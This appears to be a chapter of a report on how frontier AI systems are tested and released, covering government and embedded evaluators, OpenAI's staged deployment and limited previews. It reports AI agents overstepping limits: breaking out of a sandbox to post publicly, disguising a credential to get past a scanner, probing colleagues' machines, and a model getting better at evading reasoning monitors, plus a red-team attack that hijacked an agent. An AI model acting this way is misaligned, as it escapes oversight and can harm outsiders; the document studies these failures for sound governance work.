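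By 2025 the American institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. That July it examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could operate a computer and visit websites for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the review. CAISI's team included specialists in cybersecurity and AI agents. Early access helped the team learn how the product worked, and it later attacked the released version.

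CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's agent. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. At first CAISI thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of other protections. It then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the complete attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

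A team that examined only the software or only the model would probably have missed this attack. But CAISI apparently found the flaws after customers had the product, so early access had not been enough to catch them before release.

AISI had more access when it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, starting in May 2025. OpenAI supplied prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of the models that monitor users. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards between rounds. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses.

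A reviewer with these advantages can find faults that most attackers would not, so its successes make an attack look easier than it would be. Towards the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to defeat the whole system, and it set off many warnings while developing them. If bans had been active, OpenAI would probably have closed an attacker's account before they finished.

### What the United States asks for before release

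The federal government asks developers for early access but doesn't require it. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to develop a framework under which developers can give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly rules out using the framework to require licences or clearance.

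Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House had finalised its framework for testing models' hacking capabilities by early August. The White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore couldn't check what developers had agreed to or what would follow from a bad result.

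The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models for review before release and again after substantial changes. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment. If the government missed its deadline, they could deploy without waiting for the review. In mid-November the bill was before two House committees and had no legal effect.

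The American centre is in a weak position to do more. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials also said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that doing so could lead the centre to soften its findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money.

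### The dispute over British access

AISI's larger budget did not guarantee it access to new models. According to The Indian Express, AISI wrote in a published letter in September 2026 that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its model Mythos 5.1. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported on 25 September that the White House wanted an American review before AISI tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

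Accounts differ on how firmly the US government pressed companies to withhold their models. The Indian Express describes a request to hold them until the US had reviewed them. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* cites Bloomberg's report that the administration "told" the companies to hold them back until American authorities had judged them secure. The companies had little reason to find out whether they could refuse, since the same government had earlier blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals.

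The administration then let developers resume sharing models with AISI before release, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, soon confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't name the others, so it is unclear whether they included Mythos 5.1.

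Narayan was confident about access but said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, so it cannot legally require them to give it access. Under the June order, Britain could still in practice get access after the United States, if developers use the full 30 days for the American review before they share a model abroad.

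### Confidentiality and publication

Private evaluators usually sign non-disclosure agreements. In 2025 OpenAI said that it reviewed and approved their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It released contract excerpts, one of which treats everything an unreleased model produces as confidential, while another treats the terms of the contract as confidential. An evaluator bound by the second might need OpenAI's permission to tell readers which questions it had no chance to investigate.

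Evaluators have since gained more freedom to describe such limits. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, based on access to internal models at four developers, opens with a statement that the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR (2026) also published both the original and updated versions of its review of the Anthropic risk report, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see how METR's opinion changed during the exchange with Anthropic.

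Developers also want time before a finding is published. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI's principles for assessors include a period to fix problems first. This delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding about slow managers, which would not help attackers.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

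In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to placing independent evaluators inside the company and giving them access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise. Later that month both companies signed the White House accord, which includes a voluntary pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's first named outside reviewer was Accenture, a consultancy. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Accenture for this work and that the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess, a condition Accenture does not seem to meet.

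On 15 October Anthropic announced it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish its own risk assessments. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the step but said that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. They will have as many documents to read as an employee does while they design their own tests. His objection is sound if readers expect a full audit, but six people can still investigate a few important questions in much more depth than they could from outside.

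OpenAI took until 16 November to announce agreements with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers the following work:

| Evaluator | Subject | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a second assessment of its monitors planned | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
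| Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire, which analyses models' internal activity | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

The evaluators can see some of the material OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce will see at least one internal-only model, raw reasoning and many past transcripts. It can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends.

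Outside reviewers have particular difficulty talking to employees. Apollo may speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said employees help reviewers find their blind spots.

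Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work essential.

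An employee may hesitate to speak even with approval. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

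Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI chose credible evaluators and useful questions but has not met Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, mainly because OpenAI controls so many of the terms. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these assessments. The evaluators' own descriptions support the critics on the narrow point that this is not employee-like access. By late November, METR's team had begun work inside Anthropic, while much of OpenAI's programme had been agreed but not started.

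### The evaluator as a weak point

Outside review makes the developer depend on another organisation's security as well as its own. The evaluator may hold dangerous outputs, a list of unfixed flaws and logins to a model without safeguards. The limits it sets for tests can also fail, as Irregular's and AISI's did in 2026.

When an evaluator tests several developers' models, a problem caused by one model can affect another. In the AISI incident, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that another developer's agent had left in public. OpenAI could have checked every detail of its own model's set-up without learning that the token existed.

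Suppose Ruth Pell, the security chief in the invoicing test, hires a firm to attack the coding agent before its release. The contract should start with the claim the firm will test, the permitted targets and the safeguards the firm may remove. It should also name the person who must approve any internet connection. One party should be responsible for the whole test environment, even if the other supplies parts of it, so that no connection goes unchecked, as happened with Anthropic and Irregular.

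For every run, the firm should send Pell the same proof of isolation that her own team produces: a failed test connection and a dated record. A promise in the contract isn't enough. If several customers share the firm's machines, the record should identify the shared services, but it doesn't need to name the other customers.

The clause on later faults is easy to get wrong because many contracts require notice only if an incident affects the customer's own data, passwords or test. Suppose the firm discovers in June, while working for another customer, that one version of its harness had an open internet connection. It used the same version for 40 of Pell's 120 runs in March. Under the usual clause, the firm might never tell her, even though her agent could have contacted strangers without anyone knowing.

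A commentary in SC Media recommends tying the duty to report to the infrastructure instead. The firm would have to report any serious defect in a configuration, harness or shared service that the customer's runs passed through, no matter whose test revealed it. The notice should list the affected runs and dates, the control that failed, any outside network activity and the evidence still missing. Customers would also have the right to have the firm check whether a newly found fault affected their past runs. A firm that agrees to this has a reason to keep good records from the start.

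The contract also needs a deadline for telling the developer that test runs have gone out of scope. AISI stopped its runs on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August that the runs had gone out of scope. Six days may be reasonable for a full explanation, but a developer that hears within hours can search its own records and warn anyone at risk. Pell should ask for a short first notice, even if the firm doesn't yet understand what happened.

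### Independence and the need for access

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that payment never depends on the result. Some decline payment, including Transluce, which is taking no fee for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Refusing money helps an evaluator stay independent, but one that needs another invitation next year still has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

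A company's control over an outside review matters more for some findings than for others. OpenAI had good reason to welcome CAISI's report of a flaw that criminals could have used against its customers, and it fixed the flaw at once. It has less reason to welcome a finding that its managers ignored warnings or that a valuable model should not be released. A favourable review of a company's conduct therefore deserves less weight if the company chose the questions and the witnesses.

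Reviewers can do some work without access to a developer's systems. The researchers who found OpenAI's agents posting on a German wiki didn't need anyone's permission, but they could study only the traces the agents had left in public. Examining a training run before it causes trouble requires inside access, and for now the developer decides who gets it.

Transluce's terms show the benefits and drawbacks of the compromise. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. But it is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. These are the systems under test that outsiders know least about, and the public will have to rely on the committee to act on anything Transluce finds in them.

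With a legal right of access, reviewers would not need the developer's goodwill. The American AI Security Act would give that right to the NSA, not to METR or Apollo. Josh Gottheimer, one of the bill's sponsors, says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. But a government reviewer answers to its own superiors, and CAISSI's silence since the summer suggests the public may learn less from an official review than from a private one with a good contract.

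## Widening access before release: staff use, previews and demonstrations

Developers give only a few outside evaluators access to a system to look for faults. Before general release, the system usually also reaches people for other purposes. The developer's own staff use it in their work, selected customers get it in a limited preview, and visitors watch someone demonstrate it. Each setting keeps some test limits and drops others.

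| Setting | Who could come to harm | Limits that usually remain | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use | Employees, people whose data the company holds, and any outsider the system can reach | Approved groups of staff, monitoring, classifiers and account permissions | The developer |
| Limited preview | The admitted organisations, their customers and anyone connected to their systems | An admission list, a contract, monitoring and the power to cut off a user | The developer decides who enters; each organisation decides what to connect |
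| Demonstration | An audience that the presenter misleads; outsiders, if the system has a live connection | Prepared tasks, invented data, an operator and a short running time | The person who owns the risk of the test |

People can easily underestimate the exposure from staff use, because the word "internal" describes only who can log in and not what the system can reach.

### OpenAI's three stages

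On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published a document that divides the life of a frontier model into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes the document in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

During research, staff train, test and use the model in isolated environments. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It gives three reasons for being strict at this stage. The model's safety training is unfinished. Researchers sometimes run the model in larger set-ups than customers get, as when 10,000 agents worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. And during training, a model takes huge numbers of actions that nobody examines one by one.

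Control Room can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, and Raj reports that it refuses every request if the service fails. But the 35 seconds start only after someone or something has decided to stop the job, so a faster switch would not shorten the time before that decision. When an agent queried an outside chatbot on 20 September, before Control Room existed, a monitor detected it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. Staff stopped the run about two and a half hours after that.

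In internal deployment, employees use the model for real work outside the isolated environment, for example in a staff version of ChatGPT. This gives the model access to the internet and to OpenAI's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk, because the model's actions can directly affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products.

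The safety review before each move to the next stage covers both the model and its safeguards. For staff use, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and its monitorability, meaning how easily a monitor can recognise misconduct. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that does not. Some tests check for particular failures, such as bypassing a security restriction. Others replay records of employees' work with Codex to see how the new model tends to behave in the same situations.

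When staff get access to the model, OpenAI applies the same classifiers against cyber and biological misuse as in the public version. Employees who use Codex must generally have its auto-review turned on, and monitors check all the model's output, mainly for signs that data is leaving the company. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) adds that the company audits current internal traffic and tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

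External deployment adds further safety tests, automated attacks on the safeguards and, for the most capable models, testing by outsiders. Staff also review the alerts from internal use to see whether the model's behaviour has changed. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage. OpenAI says it will stop training or hold back a release if the evidence falls short of its standards. According to an account of the document, OpenAI also accepts that the safety cases it is introducing will slow its releases, but says they should give it more confidence.

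The scheme relies heavily on the tests and monitors at the second stage, when the model is no longer isolated. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* discusses the system card (the developer's report on capabilities and safety tests) for two later OpenAI models, which staff had used under controls similar to those for customers. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning, and it showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. Better evasion weakens the monitoring of staff use, and awareness of being evaluated makes the review before staff use less reliable. Mowshowitz expects that monitors that read reasoning will soon be of little use in the cases that matter most, though he accepts that for now they can catch some attempts at sabotage or escape if they also check the model's actions.

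### The pause in staff use

OpenAI had already had to withdraw a model from staff use. A limited group of employees had been using it under monitoring. The model could work alone for very long periods, and in May 2026 OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes what went wrong.

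Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into the limits of a sandbox, but this one often kept trying. In one internal evaluation, it worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's rules, which ask entrants to submit results on GitHub. After about an hour, it found a weakness in the sandbox and posted its entry publicly.

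OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the idea and used it. Several later record-breaking entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating on the same contest. The leak seems to have hurt nobody, but closing the page would have been just as ineffective if the model had posted customers' data or attack code.

In another case, the model tried to recover private solutions that other systems had submitted to the problem it was solving, which were stored on the evaluation's servers. A scanner that looks for login credentials blocked its first attempt. The model then disguised the credential to get past the scanner and told the user it was doing so. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a safeguard that checks only whether the next action is allowed will miss this kind of plan. The longer an agent works, the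 more steps there are in which such a plan can go unnoticed, whether or not the agent means to hide it.

OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, since its models had been getting worse at this as the work went on. It also added the monitor that follows a whole course of work and can pause the session, and gave users a better view of what the model had done.

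Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, a label that deserves some caution. In one missed case, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command to end every process it had permission to, which did no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI published no counts, and it notes that a replayed model doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, so some of the apparent improvement may be luck.

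Limited access resumed several weeks before the July post, and OpenAI had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards since. The post appeared on the same day that responders linked the company's agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. The two statements don't conflict, because the post was about staff use of one model and the break-in came from evaluations with reduced safeguards. Still, a reader in July could easily have thought the reassurance applied to every setting.

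OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of evaluations can predict everything, so access should widen gradually, with someone able to pause it. The case supports this, because staff use exposed failures that OpenAI's deployment evaluations had missed, and the small number of users made them easier to find. But staff use was itself a test of a system that could reach the outside world, and the strangers on GitHub had not agreed to take part.

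### Three gaps in regulation

No law required OpenAI to ask anyone's permission before it restored its staff's access to the model. Kwon and Casper examined the EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice, the California and New York laws, and the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, and found the same three gaps in how they handle internal deployment.

The rules assume that a company develops a system and then deploys it. Inside a company, there may be no clear moment of deployment, because staff can come to depend on an experimental model one new use at a time. This makes it unclear when the rules apply. Even where a rule clearly covers internal use, the company may be able to decide how much risk is acceptable. The EU code lets signatories define which risks they accept, so a developer could treat its own offices as a low-risk setting and in practice exempt itself from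 strict measures. The federal bill would require all covered developers to take part in evaluations, but its ban on non-compliant deployment would not affect a system that never leaves the developer.

A one-time compliance assessment can go out of date quickly when a system is used only by staff. Customers want a product that stays the same for a while, which gives regulators a version to assess, but staff tools lack that pressure. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily on its own data and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, even though no single change looked important. The EU code calls for a new assessment when the old justification no longer holds, but the developer judges when that is. The state laws add quarterly summaries, but the system may have changed again since a summary was written.

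Developers can do more than the rules require. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework says that its risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", but this wording doesn't commit the company to doing so. The monitoring of all staff use is a stronger safeguard because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing that the model has changed. However, the findings go to OpenAI rather than to a regulator.

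A tool used only by staff doesn't attract the complaints, press coverage and independent research that a product on sale does, so only developers know which systems exist and what they can do. Kwon and Casper point out that an authority may need to know a system's size and use before it has the power to ask about them. New York's register identifies developers for officials to watch but doesn't list the systems those developers run. Both states receive summaries without the underlying test data. The EU code requires detailed model reports only when a model goes on the market.

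Incident reports and whistleblowers fill part of this gap, usually after something has gone wrong. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and according to IT Pro the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in just one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. These are allegations, but the state has evidently learned more than the quarterly summaries require. OpenAI now lets any employee propose an incident for publication, and the company's own Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements about whether to publish it. The first embedded assessments may help more because, according to OpenAI's announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz, they concentrate on models in training and internal use.

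Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could depend on what a system does rather than what the company calls it. A duty might begin when the organisation relies on the system for important work, when the system can reach sensitive infrastructure, or when it runs with reduced safeguards. The model in OpenAI's July post would probably have met at least one of these conditions while it was still officially internal. But regulators would have to trust the company's own account of how much it relies on the system. A limit on the total computing power a system uses would be easier to check, but it would cover some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones.

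A company can tell fairly easily that it relies on an agent if staff have stopped doing the work themselves. In the invoicing test, engineers had already fixed the old bugs, so nobody needed the agent's answers. If the engineers later stop fixing new bugs because the agent does it, the company has deployed the agent, regardless of how the authorisation is worded.

### Three limited previews

A limited preview gives selected outsiders access to an unreleased or partly released system. Three frontier models had limited previews in 2026, on different terms.

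Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April through a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme gave access to large technology and security companies, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model defensively, to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and set a price for further use. It did not plan to make the model generally available. Limiting access to chosen partners was the most visible safeguard, but outsiders still got in, partly through a contractor's access.

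OpenAI limited access to GPT-6 Astra by capability. From 3 September it released a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users. Axios reported at the time that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI planned to widen that access through Daybreak, its programme for vetted cyber defenders, with less restrictive safeguards. By November, 日本時事新聞 reports, the company was presenting Daybreak and Rosalind, a similar programme for life scientists, as safeguards themselves, because they keep the strongest capabilities away from attackers. After release, OpenAI also searches for misuse across several accounts, which a filter on a single conversation can't do.

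Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access. Business Today described the model as built for longer work tasks. Britain's AISI was also testing it in October, so at least two kinds of outsider could have had access at the same time for different purposes.

### Test or deployment

A system can be called a "preview" whether or not it is under test, so it helps to ask what the access is for, whether anyone relies on the outputs, and whether anyone pays.

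| Preview | Purpose | Reliance on outputs | Payment | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Defending real software | High once partners repair systems on the strength of its findings | Credits, then a price | Restricted deployment |
| GPT-6 Astra, full cyber functions | Testing for the small first group; defence work under Daybreak | Low for testers, high for defenders | Settles little, since a defender may rely on free access | A test that turns into a restricted deployment |
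| Gemini 4 Argon | Evaluation at AISI; long work tasks for business users | None needed at AISI; high if a business hands over real work | A paid business account would point to deployment | A test at AISI, probably deployment elsewhere |

Payment is the weakest of the three criteria. A developer may pay testers, or charge them, without changing what they do, and a hospital may rely on a free pilot to run its appointments. Purpose is a better criterion, but the parties state their own purposes and may have several. Anthropic presumably learned a great deal about Mythos Preview from its partners, and a company could cite that as grounds for calling such a programme a test. The same ambiguity affects California's exemption for access whose primary purpose is evaluation.

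Reliance is the hardest sign of use to disguise. If the developer withdrew the system, users would have to find another way to do their work, while testers would only lose a measurement. By that standard, Mythos Preview was in use from the day a partner began repairing software because of it. This needn't count against Anthropic, which had good reasons to let defenders find flaws before attackers had a similar model. But the decision required the same evidence as a deployment, including proof that the safeguards worked for these users on these systems.

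Astra's restricted functions show how a test can become regular use without a clear boundary. On 5 November, OpenAI's *Safety* page listed an announcement of GPT-6 Cyber, a cybersecurity agent, under the category "Product". A developer in that position should set an end date for each tester's permission and decide again before that person continues as a customer.

### What an admission list leaves open

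In an opinion piece for TechRadar, an engineer who works on AI security standards objects that restricted access is only the vendor's admission process, though it sounds like a security control. Admitting a bank from the waiting list doesn't establish whether the model is safe to connect to the bank's source code.

The break-in at Hugging Face supports his point. OpenAI's own researchers were running the evaluation during which it happened, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face.

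A list of admitted organisations reduces the number of chances for something to go wrong. Suppose a system does serious unrequested harm once in 10,000 tasks. If 50 admitted organisations each give it 200 tasks a day, the developer should expect about one such event a day. If a general release brings ten million tasks a day, it should expect about 1,000. The list cuts the total by a factor of a thousand but does not change the rate per task. The developer can also warn all 50 organisations' security teams by telephone.

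The rate per task could even be higher in a preview. Defenders may get weaker safeguards so that the model will help with attack techniques, and they have reason to use it on their most sensitive systems. One bad event at a company that maintains widely used software could do more damage than many events in ordinary chats. The objection therefore holds for unintended actions, but it understates what a list can do against misuse.

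The TechRadar piece proposes five checks, each of which should end in a decision to connect the system or not:

- **Access.** Can the organisation trace every route into the model's environment, including those of the vendor's support staff and contractors?
- **Data.** Does it know which code, prompts, logs and findings leave its network?
- **Capability.** Is the model limited to observing and analysing unless a separate policy system approves an action?
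- **Containment.** Can staff revoke access within a set time and preserve logs that the model can't alter?
- **Accountability.** Can one person pause or end the use without calling a committee?

The capability check is the most useful because it separates four levels of permission: observe, analyse, recommend and act. At the first two levels, the model reads a copy of the code or summarises logs, and the author sees data exposure as the main danger. When the model recommends a repair, a person must check the repair before it reaches the live system. When it acts, for example by changing a rule or running a script, each action needs approval, a log entry and a plan for reversing it.

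His view of the lower levels now looks a little optimistic, because it depends on the read-only limit holding, and OpenAI's agents broke through limits of that kind. A bank that joins a preview should start at the lowest level and also isolate the model's copy of the code from everything else. The access check will be hard to complete because a vendor may not want to list its contractors, but the intrusion into Mythos Preview gives a bank good reason to insist that it does.

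### Demonstrating a system that nobody has approved

A well-prepared demonstration exposes fewer machines than a preview, but it carries a particular danger that the audience will draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose the invoicing company wants to show its coding agent to customers at a trade fair while the two-week test is still running. The existing authorisation covers only fixing old bugs for a measurement, so Ruth Pell has to approve the demonstration separately. Her team could proceed as follows.

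1. **Prepare the tasks.** Carys Lowe picks three bugs that the agent has fixed before and rehearses each ten times with the same model build and harness. If the agent does anything out of scope in rehearsal, that task is no longer a candidate.
2. **Invent the data.** The invoices, customers and addresses are all fictional, and web addresses use the reserved ending .example.
3. **Remove live accounts.** The agent runs in its usual sandbox on a clean computer. The presenter's own laptop is a poor choice, because it probably holds an email login, a saved password or a connection to the office.
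4. **Separate the presenter from the operator.** Martin Szabo talks to the audience. Ivo Brandt watches the agent's actions on another screen and can cut it off without asking. A presenter in the middle of a sentence will be slow to stop a run that is going badly.
5. **State the status plainly.** A sign on the screen stays there throughout: "This system is under test. We have not approved it for use, and it is not for sale." Szabo also says so aloud at the start.
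6. **Close the session.** Brandt revokes the credential, stores the log as for any other run and wipes the computer.

Visitors will ask to try their own tasks. Because of the risk of prompt injection, Szabo should refuse or let them choose from the three rehearsed tasks. A recording of a successful rehearsal is a sensible backup. If he uses it, he should tell the audience it is a recording.

Prepared tasks make a demonstration safer but also more misleading, because they show the agent at its best. Szabo can correct for this by saying how many rehearsals succeeded, for example 27 of 30, and that Lowe chose bugs the agent was already known to handle. He must also not leave a login with an interested customer, because that would turn the demonstration into a limited preview that nobody has authorised.

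### Trade-fair rules in EU law

EU product law has long had rules for showing physical goods before they comply. Under the Machinery Directive of 2006, member states must not prevent a company from showing a non-compliant machine at a trade fair, provided a visible sign makes clear that it doesn't comply and won't be available until it does. The exhibitor must also take adequate measures to protect people while the machine is running. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 has a similar clause, which requires a sign explaining that the device is for presentation or demonstration only.

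The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which covers software as well as connected devices, comes closest to what an AI developer needs. It allows companies to present and use non-compliant products, including prototypes, at trade fairs, demonstrations and similar events, with a visible sign that they don't comply. A company may also make unfinished software available for testing, but only for as long as the tests require and with a sign that it doesn't comply and isn't available for any other purpose. This is almost a rule for limited previews, but it would suit an agent that customers install on their own computers better than a model they reach only through a website, because the act generally leaves pure online services to other laws. Most of the act's duties apply from December 2027.

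The AI Act seems to have no equivalent clause on trade fairs. This may not matter for most demonstrations, since showing a system to an audience probably doesn't put it on the market or into service. The exclusion for research, testing and development also helps, although a sales presentation is not clearly research. The uncertainty grows once visitors take part. An exhibitor who runs an unapproved hiring system on real applicants' CVs is doing more than showing it, and may need to meet the conditions for real-world testing.

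A product that contains AI can also fall under two laws. The clause in the Medical Device Regulation exempts a diagnostic device shown at a fair from that regulation's requirements, but it can't exempt the device from the AI Act. An express clause in the AI Act would easily remove the doubt about whether such a device may be shown. The clause should require protective measures as well as a sign, as the machinery rule does, because a sign informs only visitors at the stand, while an agent running there may reach the servers of people elsewhere.

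## Deciding whether the limits can be lifted

Suppose the invoicing test ends on 12 February with a good result. The coding agent has fixed 41 of the 60 old bugs, and the logs contain no attempt at a prohibited action. The engineers want to use the agent every day on new bugs. Ruth Pell has to decide whether two weeks in a sealed sandbox justify that. This is a deployment decision, so she can't make it by extending the test.

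### What changes when the test ends

Some test results carry over to ordinary use better than others. If the agent had once altered the program's tests to pass them, Pell would know that it can do so, whoever uses it next. It never tried in these 60 runs, but that doesn't rule out its trying in ordinary use. Comparisons between builds carry over fairly well. If build 4.3 oversteps twice as often as build 4.2 on the same tasks, it will probably also overstep more often in ordinary use, though Pell still won't know how often either will.

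| What changes | In the test | In daily use | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Two engineers who know the rules | Forty engineers, some in a hurry and perhaps one with a grudge | How the agent handles careless or malicious instructions |
| Tasks | Old bugs with known fixes | New bugs, some of which nobody can fix | What the agent does when it is stuck |
| Duration | Two hours per run | Whole working days | Whether it forgets its instructions |
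| Tools | Packages already in the sandbox | Email, a bug tracker and online documentation | What it does with an open connection |
| Scale | 60 runs | Thousands a year, many at the same time | Rare failures, and what agents do when they can reach one another |
| Test limits | A sandbox, a boundary check and close supervision | Whatever Pell decides to keep | Whether the good behaviour came from the agent or from the limits |

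It is easy to underestimate how much risk a longer run adds. If the agent has a 1% chance of overstepping in any two-hour period, and the periods are independent, its chance of overstepping at least once in 20 hours is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. The real chance could be higher, since OpenAI's models had been getting worse at retaining instructions as a task went on.

The loss of the test's own limits matters most, because good behavior inside strict limits shows only that a system is safe with those limits. The agent never emailed a customer, but it had no email account, so that doesn't show how it would use one. Pell should count attempts as well as effects. If the agent had tried five times to reach the internet and the sandbox had blocked every attempt, the test would have harmed nobody, but the attempts would be a strong reason to keep the sandbox.

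OpenAI ran into this problem when a small group of employees began using its long-running model and saw new kinds of failure that its evaluations had missed. A team can catch more of these failures by testing on real work. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes a method in which OpenAI replays earlier conversations with a new model, after protecting users' privacy, to estimate how the model will behave after launch. For coding agents, it simulates the tool calls so the model doesn't touch live systems. OpenAI says the method improved its risk estimates and exposed one form of cheating before release. But the old conversations contain only what people asked of older models. If a new model can work alone for days, users will give it tasks nobody thought to request before.

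### How much a clean record proves

AISI's July test consisted of 122 runs, ten of which included out-of-scope actions. Imagine that all 122 had been clean. If the runs are independent, setting (1 − *p*)¹²² to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on *p*, the true rate of bad runs:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/122) ≈ 0.024, or 2.4%.

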